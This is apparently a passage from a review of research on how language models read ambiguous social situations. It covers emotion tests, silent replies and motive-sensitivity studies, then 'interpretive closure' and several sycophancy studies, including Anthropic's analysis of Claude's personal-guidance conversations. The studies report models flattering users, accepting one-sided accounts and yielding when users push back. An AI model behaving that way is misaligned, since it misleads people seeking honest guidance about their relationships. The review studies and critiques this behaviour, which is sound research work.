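| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | Strategies classed as healthy or unhealthy | 86% | 56% |
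| Managing other people's emotions at work (GECo) | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |
| Average | | 81% | 56% |

The human average may be a little low as a standard, since several of those samples were mostly students. In a later part of the project, 467 British and American adults took the original tests, two of which were shortened, and averaged 62%, which still leaves a gap of nearly 20 points.

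The models clearly know a lot about emotions, but the tests' answer keys limit what we can conclude from this. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the obvious choice, but regret would be a better answer if the supervisor left because Alfonso had reported him and Alfonso now thinks his report was exaggerated. The item is still fair because "most likely" makes it a question about what people in Alfonso's position usually feel. Someone who asks a chatbot about a message wants to know what one particular person felt, and a model that knows how people usually feel may still get that wrong.

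Some answer keys also favor test-takers who know specialist vocabulary. In one question, Rachel is at a concert with her best friends, wants to sing and dance, and wishes the moment could last forever. The options for what she feels include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness", and only one pair earns the point. Someone who picks the wrong pair has still mostly understood how Rachel feels. Models have presumably been trained on far more psychology text than most test-takers have read, which must help when the key follows textbook definitions.

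One of the six models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76% on these tests, but it belonged to the group of models that reached an F1 of only 0.40 on Li and colleagues' social media posts, discussed in the previous section. This comparison is rough, because the two measures use different scales and naming any of 28 emotions is harder than picking one of five options. Still, good performance on stories written to have an answer evidently doesn't fully carry over to texts that people wrote for other reasons.

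### Replies without words

*Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tested models on characters who respond without words, unlike those in the stories so far. Eo and Lim wrote 50 situations in which one person says something and the other responds. Each situation had four versions of the response: silence (shown as three dots), an emoji, a described movement, and an indirect verbal reply. The model chose the best of five interpretations.

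In one test situation, A asks B for help moving house at the weekend. If B answers "Oh, my legs hurt", nearly every model identifies this as a refusal. If B instead says nothing, the answer scored as correct is that B is indirectly refusing.

Accuracy fell when the reply contained no words. The largest drops were in very small models, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama falling the most, from 96% to 37%. Among larger models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 94% to 54%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from 96% to 73%. People's accuracy fell only from 99% to 91%. Silent replies were the hardest for the models, which averaged 45% on them, and movements were the easiest, at 67%.

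Eo and Lim examined the errors of three models and found that only 11% to 23% were misinterpretations, such as taking B's silence for a yes. The scores therefore don't show that the models misread silence about half the time. More than half of the errors were vague descriptions, for instance that A is asking a question and B isn't responding. That description is true but earns no points because it leaves out what B meant. Eo and Lim acknowledge that literal descriptions aren't inherently wrong.

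The answer key is justified only because the instructions tell the model to assume that both people are faithfully taking part in the conversation, which rules out the possibility that B is driving or has fallen asleep. When the researchers removed that instruction, scores fell in all four models they retested. They take this as a sign that inferring intent is harder in realistic conditions, which is probably true. But the change also removed the reason for treating the silence as a refusal, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible.

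Showing the models a few solved examples first (in-context learning) helped the larger ones considerably, o3 most of all, while the smallest got slightly worse. The examples may have taught the models something about silence and gestures. They may also have shown that the correct answers were interpretations rather than descriptions. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points, largely because the model kept choosing literal answers, which fits the second explanation.

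That only partly excuses the models, since the human participants worked out what the test required without examples. Models also do worse than people on video. On *MimeQA*, a set of questions about mime performances, models generally scored 20–30% and people scored 86%, although the models also struggled to recognise the imaginary objects.

### Motives with and without a price tag

People often speak because they want something, and a good listener takes that into account. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models do the same, first in controlled experiments and then with real advertisements.

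In the main controlled experiment, characters ranging from a stranger to someone close recommended an option in finance, property or medicine, and each would earn a stated amount if the listener took the advice. The model rated how good the option was, how much it trusted each character, and how attractive the payment would be to that character. The researchers compared the model's rating of the option with a mathematical account of how a rational listener would use the trust and payment ratings.

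In that account, a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing

λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's gain),

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation to how good the option is likely to be. Suppose a bad investment would cost the listener $20 and pay the speaker $100 (invented figures). For a close friend with λ = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8, so she wouldn't recommend it. For a salesman with λ = 0.2, it is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 100 = 76, so he would. The friend's recommendation is therefore some evidence that the investment is good, while the salesman's is hardly any.

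GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.91 with the rational account, and those of three other large models correlated at 0.79 to 0.88. All four models' ratings were also close to human ratings. Models trained to reason at length before answering had lower correlations, at 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three models for the same kinds of ratings. The correlations with the rational account fell to between about 0 and 0.19. When they added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlations rose, but never above 0.31.

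Wu and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to motives in simple settings but less reliable in realistic ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. In the controlled experiment, a model judged all 16 combinations of character and payment in a single conversation, which made the differences between them obvious, whereas it judged each advertisement separately. All the advertisements were also paid promotions, so the speakers' incentives may have varied less, and low variation tends to reduce a correlation.

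The scores also measure consistency rather than accuracy. The rational account used the model's own ratings of trust and incentives, and nobody checked whether the products were good or whether the YouTubers believed what they said. A model that wrongly distrusted every channel could still have scored well if its opinions of the products followed from its distrust.

Even so, the benefit of the added sentence suggests that the models had some ability to allow for motives but didn't use it until reminded. The controlled stories hardly required a reminder because they stated who was speaking and what that person stood to gain, but people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot rarely say what each side stood to gain.

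### Evidence of real skill

A common objection to high scores is that the models have seen the tests before. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's training data probably included the older theory-of-mind items, so the model might have memorised their wording. Strachan and colleagues anticipated this by writing new items for four of their five tests, and GPT-4 did no worse on them. They admit that this is a weak check for the false-belief and faux pas tests, because the stories in each test have the same structure and a model could learn a shortcut. It is a better check for the hinting test and the strange stories, which required the models to explain in their own words what a character meant.

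Tomer Ullman raised another objection in 2023 by showing that small changes to false-belief stories could make models fail. For example, if the box in a story is transparent, a character can see that someone has moved the object inside, but the models often answered as though she couldn't. Strachan and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT models, but they also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Failing on these stories is therefore not good evidence that a model or a person lacks theory of mind.

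Memorisation also can't easily explain how well ChatGPT-4 *wrote* tests. Schlegel and colleagues had it write 105 new scenarios with answers, and human raters judged that 88% of them weren't closely similar to any original scenario. Overall, people found the new tests about as difficult as the old ones (63% correct against 62%), and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other. Individual tests matched less closely, though. The new version of STEM was much easier than the original (93% correct against 69%), and the new version of GEMOK-Blends was much harder.

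Other groups have reported similar results with other tests. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found that large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* found no difference between ChatGPT-4 and typically developing people on an advanced theory-of-mind test.

Together, these results are good evidence that large models can draw sensible conclusions about people from an adequate description, often about as well as an ordinary person. They don't show whether models do this the way people do, but that may not matter to someone who wants advice. If the man with the message gave a chatbot the whole exchange, an honest history of the couple's quarrels about weekends away, and his partner's account, he could reasonably expect a useful interpretation.

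A high score may mean less for a model than for a person. Psychologists trust emotional intelligence tests partly because people with the skills being tested often do better at work and in relationships. That link may not hold for a model, which might do very well on written scenarios but badly in a long conversation with an upset user.

### Items without an answer

None of these scores shows whether a model can recognise that a question has no answer. The emotional intelligence tests offer no "cannot tell" option. Eo and Lim's test includes options that only describe what happened, but they always count as wrong. In the original faux pas test, "it's unclear" also counts as wrong.

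Suppose two models each answer 81 of 100 social reasoning items correctly (the numbers are invented). Someone then removes the decisive clue from every story. The first model still names emotions and intentions, while the second answers that the story doesn't give enough information. The second model is much safer for someone asking what the sender of a five-word message meant, but both have the same score on the original test. If the second model also declines to answer ten original items it would have got right, its score drops to 71, and a developer choosing by score would pick the first model, which guesses even when the clue is missing.

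A fairer test would include both versions of each story and give credit for noticing the difference. For the invented message, the correct answer would be "annoyed" in the version with the slammed door and "cannot tell" in the version without it.

The reunion stories come close to this design, because the neutral version, in which Amanda only asks where the bar is, doesn't show whether she remembers Michael. GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers to neutral versions, compared with 28 of 303 for people. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 were never unsure. The study didn't mark any of these answers right or wrong, so GPT-4 gained no points for the caution that had lost it points on the curtains story.

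## What do models answer when several readings fit the evidence?

None of the tests in the previous section rewarded a model for leaving a question open. Yuan and colleagues gave models only questions that they thought should stay open, and counted how often the models closed them anyway. They call this *interpretive closure*, which means giving one settled account of an underdetermined situation, or giving advice that presupposes one. If the man asks about "Fine. Do what you want." a chatbot closes the question by replying that his partner is hurt, or by telling him to cancel the trip without explaining the remark.

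Closure isn't always harmful. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a broader version, in which a model picks one meaning for a term that legitimately has several, such as "qualified" when an employer asks for the most qualified applicant. They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful, and object only when this does harm, for example because the user stops considering the alternatives. If the five-word message was a reply to "Thai or pizza?", a chatbot that wrongly answers "she doesn't mind" might at worst lead to a disappointing dinner, but the same mistake about a weekend away could start a quarrel.

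### Twenty-four situations and three models

Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts, six for each of four kinds of relationship: early romance, teacher and student, workplace hierarchy, and friendships in which someone had crossed a boundary. The situations came from the first author's life, with the details changed. Each had to meet the opening section's three criteria for an underdetermined case. In one prompt, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening, then said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. In another, a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings, though nothing explicit had happened.

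Half the prompts were in the first person and half in the third, such as one about a student who says a teacher has become distant. In March 2025 the researchers sent each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and got 72 answers. Each prompt started a new conversation, with no follow-up messages. In every conversation, the researchers told the models that they were helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation and should respond naturally. This may have encouraged the models both to acknowledge several readings and to choose one, since it mentioned the ambiguity but also asked for an interpretation.

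### What counted as closure

The researchers used three codes, and a single answer could receive all of them.

*Narrative closure* means that the answer settles on one account of what happened or what the other person meant. It occurred in 29 answers. In 20 of these, the model built on the user's framing (*alignment*). Asked about the woman who laughed, Gemini treated the laughter as decisive and said there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again". In the other 9, the model replaced the user's framing with an equally definite account of its own (*reversal*). When a prompt described a student's worry that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude dismissed this as "probably reading too much into it" and proposed a different explanation for the teacher's behaviour.

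*Normative advice under uncertainty* means recommending an action that presupposes one reading. It appeared in 63 answers. One prompt was about whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". Yuan and colleagues object that this advice treats the situation as an awkwardness the friends can repair.

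*False epistemic signaling*, which also appeared in 63 answers, means using cautious words while still organising the answer around one favoured conclusion. Gemini's reply about the debt opened with the hedge "I'd lean more toward" and then gave advice that fits one reading. An invented reply to the man with the message hedges three times but offers one reading: "It's hard to know for certain, but maybe she's hurt that you chose your friends, and it's possible she wants you to notice."

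### Differences by model, relationship and narrator

Gemini gave presumptive advice in all 24 of its answers, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16. If Gemini and Claude were equally likely to give such advice, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Claude hedged while still favouring one conclusion most often, in 22 answers, and GPT-4o adopted the user's framing most often.

The relationships differed mainly in how often the models went along with the user (18 answers each):

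| Relationship | Alignment | Reversal | Presumptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early romance | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Teacher and student | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Workplace | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Friendship | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 63 |

Alignment was clearly most common in romance, but each row covers only six situations. Because all three models were given the same prompts, two or three prompts with strong hints at an answer could explain most of the difference.

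Yuan and colleagues also report that models answered differently depending on whether the narrator used the first or third person. Models aligned with the user in 13 of 36 first-person answers and 7 of 36 third-person answers. They reversed the framing in 3 first-person and 6 third-person answers. Presumptive advice was about equally common (32 first-person and 31 third-person answers), and false hedging was slightly more common in first-person answers (33 versus 30).

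The evidence that the narrator affects alignment is weak. If the narrator made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed, 13 alignments for first-person prompts and 7 for third-person prompts, would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The whole gap comes from two of the four relationships. First-person prompts about friendships or about teachers and students produced seven alignments, while third-person prompts produced none. For romance and workplaces combined, the counts were six and seven.

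The researchers suggest that power may contribute to the contrast, because it was largest in teacher-student relationships, though they say they have too little data to claim that models side with authority. But the contrast was nearly as large in friendships, which don't usually have a hierarchy. The wording of the prompts may explain more. In one first-person example, the user describes the cold supervisor and asks "Am I overthinking this?", which gives the model a suspicion to confirm or dismiss. The third-person example about the distant teacher asks what might be going on, which invites a list of possibilities.

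### The headline doesn't match the counts

In the study's best-known result, only 9 of 72 answers (12.5%) preserved genuine uncertainty. These answers had to acknowledge that the question was unresolved, avoid settling on one reading, and give no presumptive advice. Yuan and colleagues' counts by model contradict their description of the nine as free of every form of closure they coded.

| Model | Answers | Without presumptive advice | Without false hedging | Without either |
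|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 24 | 8 | 2 | 2 at most |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 1 | 7 between GPT-4o and Gemini | 1 at most |
| Gemini | 24 | 0 | (counted above) | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 9 | 9 | 3 at most |

Of the 72 answers, nine lacked presumptive advice and nine lacked false hedging. Eight of the nine without presumptive advice came from Claude, but only two Claude answers lacked false hedging, so between zero and three answers (at most about 4%) lacked both.

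Somebody probably subtracted 63 from 72 and took the remaining nine answers to be the open ones. If those are the nine without advice, at least six of them hedged around a favoured conclusion and shouldn't have been counted as open. Alternatively, the headline may be right and a count for one of the models wrong. Yuan and colleagues say the coded answers are public on GitHub, so anyone could settle this by counting the answers that received no code.

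If the counts by model are right, the error made the models look better than they were, and correcting it strengthens the claim that they rarely left a question open. The error is also some reason to be careful with the study's other numbers.

### Is "ask her" a form of closure?

A more serious problem is that the advice code includes advice to gather evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a friend forgot a debt or is avoiding it can ask him. A gentle conversation is sensible on either reading, and it would supply the friend's account, which the model doesn't have. For the man with the message, "cancel the trip" assumes that his partner minds, but "ask her tonight whether she'd rather you stayed" assumes little. A code that treats both as closure can penalise a model for telling the user to find out more.

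Yuan and colleagues have a partial defence, because asking isn't always neutral. An employee who asks a supervisor "Have I done something wrong?" reveals that he thinks something is wrong, and if she was only tired, he may create awkwardness. The advice about the debt also followed a stated preference for one explanation. But they don't report how many of the 63 answers mainly recommended talking to the other person. If most did, the figure largely reflects models' tendency to give that advice.

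Other researchers have classified similar advice differently. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) asked four models who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, and counted a reply suggesting "a gentle conversation" as offering perspective without an explicit judgement.

The main result would hold without the advice code, because 63 answers also received the code for false hedging. But that code has its own weakness, because its definition gives no clear way to separate real caution from cautious wording that doesn't reflect real uncertainty. Several readings can be plausible without being equally likely, and a model may reasonably favour one. In the invented poll from the opening section, 62 of 100 strangers read the message as annoyed. A chatbot that answers "she's probably annoyed, but plenty of people would mean this sincerely" favours one conclusion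 and uses a cautious word, yet it describes the poll fairly well.

The codes for false hedging and narrative closure are also hard to distinguish consistently. The coder applied the first to 63 answers and the second to only 29, so at least 34 answers, in the coder's opinion, favoured a single conclusion without settling on a single account.

The first author, who had also supplied the situations, coded the answers and discussed them with the team. The researchers developed the coding scheme from the same answers they then counted. They report no measure of agreement between coders because, they say, the study was exploratory. Agreement on codes like these might well be modest. Two annotators working for Ayad and Mitra had a kappa of only 0.45 when they judged whether a reply complied fully, partly or not at all with a request for a verdict, which seems an easier question.

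The study also lacks a human comparison. A friend who hears about the evening of laughter and is asked "What does that tell you?" would probably offer an opinion and some advice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that people settle ambiguous questions all the time, but argue that a model's answers deserve more concern. The same model answers a very large number of people, and users are perhaps more likely to treat its polished reply as final than a friend's opinion, which they would weigh against their own. This is plausible, but Yuan and colleagues measured only what models wrote, not how people used it.

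The paper's data could be used to count how often the three models contradicted each other, a test that would depend less on a coder's judgement. When two models give firm and incompatible readings of one prompt, at least one of them must be overconfident. The paper illustrates closure with a drawing of a user surrounded by models that give confident but incompatible explanations of the same event, but it doesn't report how often the models disagreed in this way.

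### Whether closure is just sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. Yuan and colleagues argue that interpretive closure is broader, because a model that reverses the user's account disagrees with the user but still settles on one reading. The nine reversals are therefore the natural cases for testing this claim.

The reversal they quote from the teacher–student prompts is poor evidence for that claim. A student who fears that a teacher thinks little of him presumably hopes to hear that he's wrong, so telling him he is "probably reading too much into it" contradicts him but also reassures him. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of measures for sycophancy in social situations, counts reassuring and empathetic language as one form of sycophancy and unquestioning acceptance of the user's framing as another. By those standards,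 Claude's reply rejects the student's framing but still has some of the reassurance of a sycophantic answer.

Third-person prompts are somewhat better evidence, and six of the nine reversals came from them. A user who asks about "a student" has no obvious stake in the answer, so sycophancy is less likely unless the model infers that he is the student. The other three reversals came from first-person prompts, and Yuan and colleagues don't say which way they went. Telling a hopeful user that his date wasn't interested would clearly not be flattery, but if all three replies told worried users that everything was fine, they could just as well be sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) notes that personal questions lack a known right answer, which makes sycophancy hard to identify in a single reply.

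The counts for advice support the claim better than the reversals do. If presumptive advice came mainly from sycophancy, it should have been more common when users described their own problems, but it was almost equally common in both kinds of prompt. Closure is therefore probably broader than sycophancy, although the study can't show how much of it is something else.

The two problems can call for opposite remedies. ELEPHANT also counts hedging and indirectness as signs of sycophancy, because a model may use them to avoid giving guidance the user needs. A reply that says "I can't tell from these five words whether she minds" leaves the question open, as Yuan and colleagues would like, but it might raise the model's sycophancy score. Training a model to hedge less could lower that score but make closure worse.

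### Other models

The study tested GPT-4o and the versions of Claude Opus and Gemini Flash available in March 2025. These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with the same prompts and codes on their successors. Three related studies offer partial evidence about other models.

Ayad and Mitra tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama on 690 requests for a verdict on a personal conflict. A model wrote the requests based on Reddit posts that had divided voters. None of the models declined to engage. Gemini gave an explicit verdict 65% of the time, while the other three more often discussed the conflict without giving one. More than half of each model's replies contained over five tentative words, such as "maybe" or "perhaps". The requests were about blame rather than intent, and the results suggest that models differ a good deal in how readily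 they commit to an answer.

*It Depends* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on words that could refer to more than one thing. When the conversation didn't settle which was meant, the models tended to choose one meaning or cover all of them, and seldom hedged or asked. The user could have answered a clarifying question in a few seconds, and the result suggests that the habit isn't limited to emotional subjects.

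The closest follow-up, *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested eight other models on ambiguous social episodes. The models worded 94% of their explanations as possibilities when asked to list explanations, but only 54% when then asked what they thought. Yuan and colleagues' prompts included both "What does that tell you?" and "What might be going on?", so part of the closure they counted may be due to the wording of their questions.

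## How do the teller's framing and persistence change the answer?

A model's answer depends partly on the wording of the question, and it may also depend on who is asking and how often. Suppose the man pastes "Fine. Do what you want." again and adds that he has been feeling low, or that he can't stop thinking about the message. Neither remark adds evidence about his partner, so if the chatbot now interprets her message differently, the change must have some other cause.

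Fong and colleagues looked for this kind of shift using MentalLoom, a set of 604 short accounts of ambiguous encounters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the accounts and were told to make the other person's behaviour fit both a friendly and an unfriendly attitude to the narrator. In one account, Alex holds out two concert tickets, invites the narrator along, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone.

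Eight other models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions each of Qwen and Mistral, then responded to every account in three conditions. In one, the user said nothing about himself. In the second, he first mentioned symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep and little enjoyment, and in the third, symptoms of social anxiety, such as avoiding strangers.

Each conversation had four turns, and the user added no facts about the event after the first. He began by asking for as many plausible explanations as possible. In the second message, he said he kept replaying the encounter and asked what the model thought. In the third, he said he still felt unsettled, and in the fourth, he said he needed a clear answer before he could stop thinking about it.

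### A score for favourable readings

Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, split each reply into separate explanations and labelled them. One label recorded whether the explanation was positive, neutral or negative towards the narrator, and another how firmly the model endorsed it. Fong and colleagues combined the two in a score called Certainty Weighted Interpretive Valence (CWIV):

CWIV = (v₁ × c₁ + v₂ × c₂ + … + vₙ × cₙ) / n

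Here n is the number of explanations. For each one, v is +1 if it is positive towards the narrator, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The weight c is 1/3 for a "possible" explanation, 2/3 for a "likely" one and 1 for one stated with high certainty.

Suppose a chatbot tells the man that his partner probably wants him to enjoy himself, but that she might be annoyed with him. The first reading is positive and likely, so it counts +2/3, and the second is negative and only possible, so it counts −1/3. The score is their average, (2/3 − 1/3) / 2 = +1/6, or about +17%. The score could rise because the chatbot offers kinder readings, endorses the kind ones more firmly, or both.

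| Average of eight models | Turn 1 (list) | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWIV, no disclosure | +3.8% | +16.4% | +9.7% | +17.7% |
| CWIV, depression | +4.9% | +17.8% | +16.5% | +20.0% |
| CWIV, social anxiety | +5.2% | +20.0% | +20.4% | +23.4% |
| "Possible" explanations, no disclosure | 93.6% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |
| "Likely" explanations, no disclosure | 1.6% | 44.6% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
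| High-certainty explanations, no disclosure | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

### What moved, and when

Without a disclosure, the score rose from +3.8% at the first turn to +17.7% at the last, mostly because the explanations became more favourable to the narrator. Positive explanations rose from 18% to 37% and negative ones fell from 10% to 6%, which made the difference between them about 3.6 times as large. The average certainty weight rose much less, from 0.37 to 0.48. "Likely" explanations became far more common, but the share stated with high certainty hardly changed.

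Some of the kinder statements late in the conversation were plain reassurance. By the last turn, about 13% of the statements that GLM labelled weren't causal explanations, compared with almost none at the start. These included flat denials that the other person meant anything by their behavior.

Fong and colleagues describe the change as stronger commitment under repeated questioning. The table supports only part of this, because the first turn asked for a list and the later ones asked for an opinion. Without a disclosure, most of the rise in commitment came at the second turn, when the question changed. After that, the user kept asking nearly the same question, and the share of "likely" explanations fell from 45% to 34%. High-certainty explanations rose from 1.9% to 4.9%, but the average certainty weight ended slightly below its second-turn level.

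The researchers also sent the final request without the earlier turns, which gives better evidence that the conversation itself mattered. The models then answered with less certainty, less reassurance and less favourable readings than after the full conversation. The difference could come from the user repeating himself, from the models building on their own earlier answers, or from both.

Models also varied widely around the averages. At the last turn without a disclosure, DeepSeek-V3.1 worded only 6% of its explanations as mere possibilities, while Mistral Small did so for 95%. A user who kept asking would usually have got a preferred explanation from DeepSeek-V3.1 and another list of possibilities from Mistral Small.

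### Mentioning depression or anxiety

At the first turn, 30% of explanations were negative overall when the user said nothing about himself, compared with 39% when he mentioned depression and 34% when he mentioned social anxiety. But either disclosure also slightly increased the share of explanations that were positive *towards the narrator*, from 18% to about 21%.

The scoring rules resolve most of the conflict. An explanation such as "she felt overwhelmed" counts as negative overall, because it attributes distress to her, but as neutral towards the narrator. A chatbot that learns the man is depressed might therefore offer more explanations about his partner's troubles and slightly fewer in which she is angry with him. Such a reply would be tactful, but nothing in her message makes it more likely to be true.

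By the last turn, the score was 2.3 points higher with a disclosure of depression than with no disclosure, and 5.7 points higher with a disclosure of social anxiety. Much of the social anxiety gap came from DeepSeek, whose score rose from +27% to +47%. Without DeepSeek, that gap would be about 3.6 points.

The disclosures could be a reason to discount a narrator's gloomy interpretation of events, since Fong and colleagues cite research in which people with depressive symptoms or social phobia tended to interpret ambiguous situations negatively. But the instructions for writing the accounts ruled out the narrator's own interpretations, so the models had none to correct. Nobody can say whether the kinder readings were less accurate either, because the episodes have no right answers.

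### Rare certainty and common closure

In MentalLoom, only 4.8% of first-turn explanations expressed high certainty, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported some form of closure in most answers. The two results are compatible because the researchers asked for and counted different things.

Asking a model for many explanations practically prevents it from settling on one. GLM's instructions treated a flat statement such as "She was distracted" as only possible if it appeared in a list of possibilities, and GLM ignored advice. If a reply listed six things the partner might have meant and then advised the man to apologise tonight, MentalLoom would record six cautious explanations, while Yuan and colleagues would count the advice as closure.

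Other features of MentalLoom's design also limit how well its exact figures apply to ordinary use. Models wrote the episodes, and a script supplied the user's side of the conversation. A single model labelled each reply once, although two psychologists checked 40 replies per condition and agreed well with its categories (kappa = 0.82). The eight models tested didn't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

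### The same conflict from both sides

MentalLoom's users describe what happened without interpreting it. People with a grievance usually interpret events, and they choose what to leave out. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested how this affects a model's verdict by presenting the same conflict from each side. They took 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all ones where the forum had sided with the poster. They paired each with a version told from the other person's point of view. The model had to give a verdict on the narrator without explaining it.

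In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while in the other version the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. Klem and Peters call it moral sycophancy when a model clears both narrators, because its judgment favors whoever is speaking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 82% of pairs through its API, the interface programmers use, and in 43% on its public website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the API.

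Klem and Peters argue that favouring both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgements. That seems too strong, because the model never sees the two versions together and they contain different information. For example, the teenager doesn't mention that the mother needed a break. A careful reader who saw the versions separately might reasonably sympathise with each narrator, and the required format ruled out the best answer, that one side of the story isn't enough. The test therefore measures how far a one-sided account determines the verdict, whether or not the cause is flattery. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

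Klem and Peters also gave the models 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and let them reply freely. GPT-4o then checked whether each reply validated the author, softened its criticism, or accepted the author's description of events. Combining these measures with the paired verdicts, sycophancy was more common on the public website for three of the four models:

| Model | Public website | API |
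|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Most research on sycophancy, including Yuan and colleagues' study of closure, uses APIs, so it may understate the sycophancy ordinary users see. Companies add instructions to their public chatbots, often to make them warmer, but the experiment couldn't show whether those instructions caused the difference. The totals also include replies that were merely kind. A chatbot can tell the man that it's natural to feel uneasy without agreeing that his partner was unfair.

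People also accept the framing of a question fairly often. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, compared eight models with human advisers on personal questions. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, and people did so in 60%. The gap was much wider for emotional validation, which models offered in 76% of replies and people in 22%.

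The user's certainty also matters. *SWAY* (2026) found that sycophancy was strongest when users expressed their views with the most commitment. The man will presumably get more agreement if he writes "She's obviously furious with me" than if he writes "Could she be annoyed?" about the same five words from his partner.

Models may also respond to what they infer the user wants. *Social Priors* (2026) asked a model what it assumed about the people behind 300 requests for advice. The model described the user as seeking validation in 27% of cases. Its stated beliefs about users had a correlation of only 0.31 with how validating its replies were, so they left most of the variation unexplained.

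### Pushback in real conversations

The scripted users in MentalLoom were persistent, but they never disagreed with the model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how its chatbot, Claude, responded to real users, who do disagree. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. An automatic classifier found that roughly 38,000 of these (6%) asked what the user should do in their personal life, and about 4,500 of those (12%) were about relationships.

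A second classifier checked the guidance conversations for sycophancy, such as excessive praise or giving in when a user objected. It flagged 9% of all the conversations, but 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, and relationships produced the most cases.

Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes agreed outright that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also reports that Claude helped users find romantic intent in ordinary friendly behaviour because they asked it to. The second pattern is a clear case of framing. Someone who asks for signs that a colleague likes him has already chosen an interpretation, and a smile, a quick reply and an offer of coffee will all seem to support it.

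Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user objected to something it had said, and 9% in the rest. Anthropic suggests that Claude has difficulty staying neutral when it is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only one side of the story.

Part of that difference may come from how it was measured. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion if no one challenges it. People may also push back more on difficult subjects, where Claude would have done worse anyway.

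Pushback also accounts for very little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users objected in 21% of these conversations and in an average of 15% in other domains. Even if every objection raised the chance of sycophancy from 9% to 18%, the extra objections would add only about half a percentage point to the rate. Most of the gap between 9% and 25% must have other causes. One-sided accounts are an obvious candidate, because people asking about a relationship nearly always describe someone who isn't there to give their side.

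Anthropic used these findings in training. It wrote artificial relationship conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new models read the earlier replies as their own, which made it harder for them to respond differently.

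Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and the rate also fell in other domains. In one conversation, a user asked whether texts they had written were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, kept changing its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 judged the texts separately from the user's feelings, saying that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

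Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between versions and it had no comparison model trained without those data. Its graders were Claude models and may have misclassified some conversations, though staff checked a small number by hand. The test conversations may favour the new models, since they come from situations that the previous models handled badly. A lower rate of sycophancy doesn't show that Claude read the absent person correctly, since nobody checked with that person.

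### Effects on the person who asked

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng and several of the same researchers tested whether users discount flattering answers enough to prevent much harm. They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. When a forum's community had judged a post's author to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the author's actions in 51% of cases.

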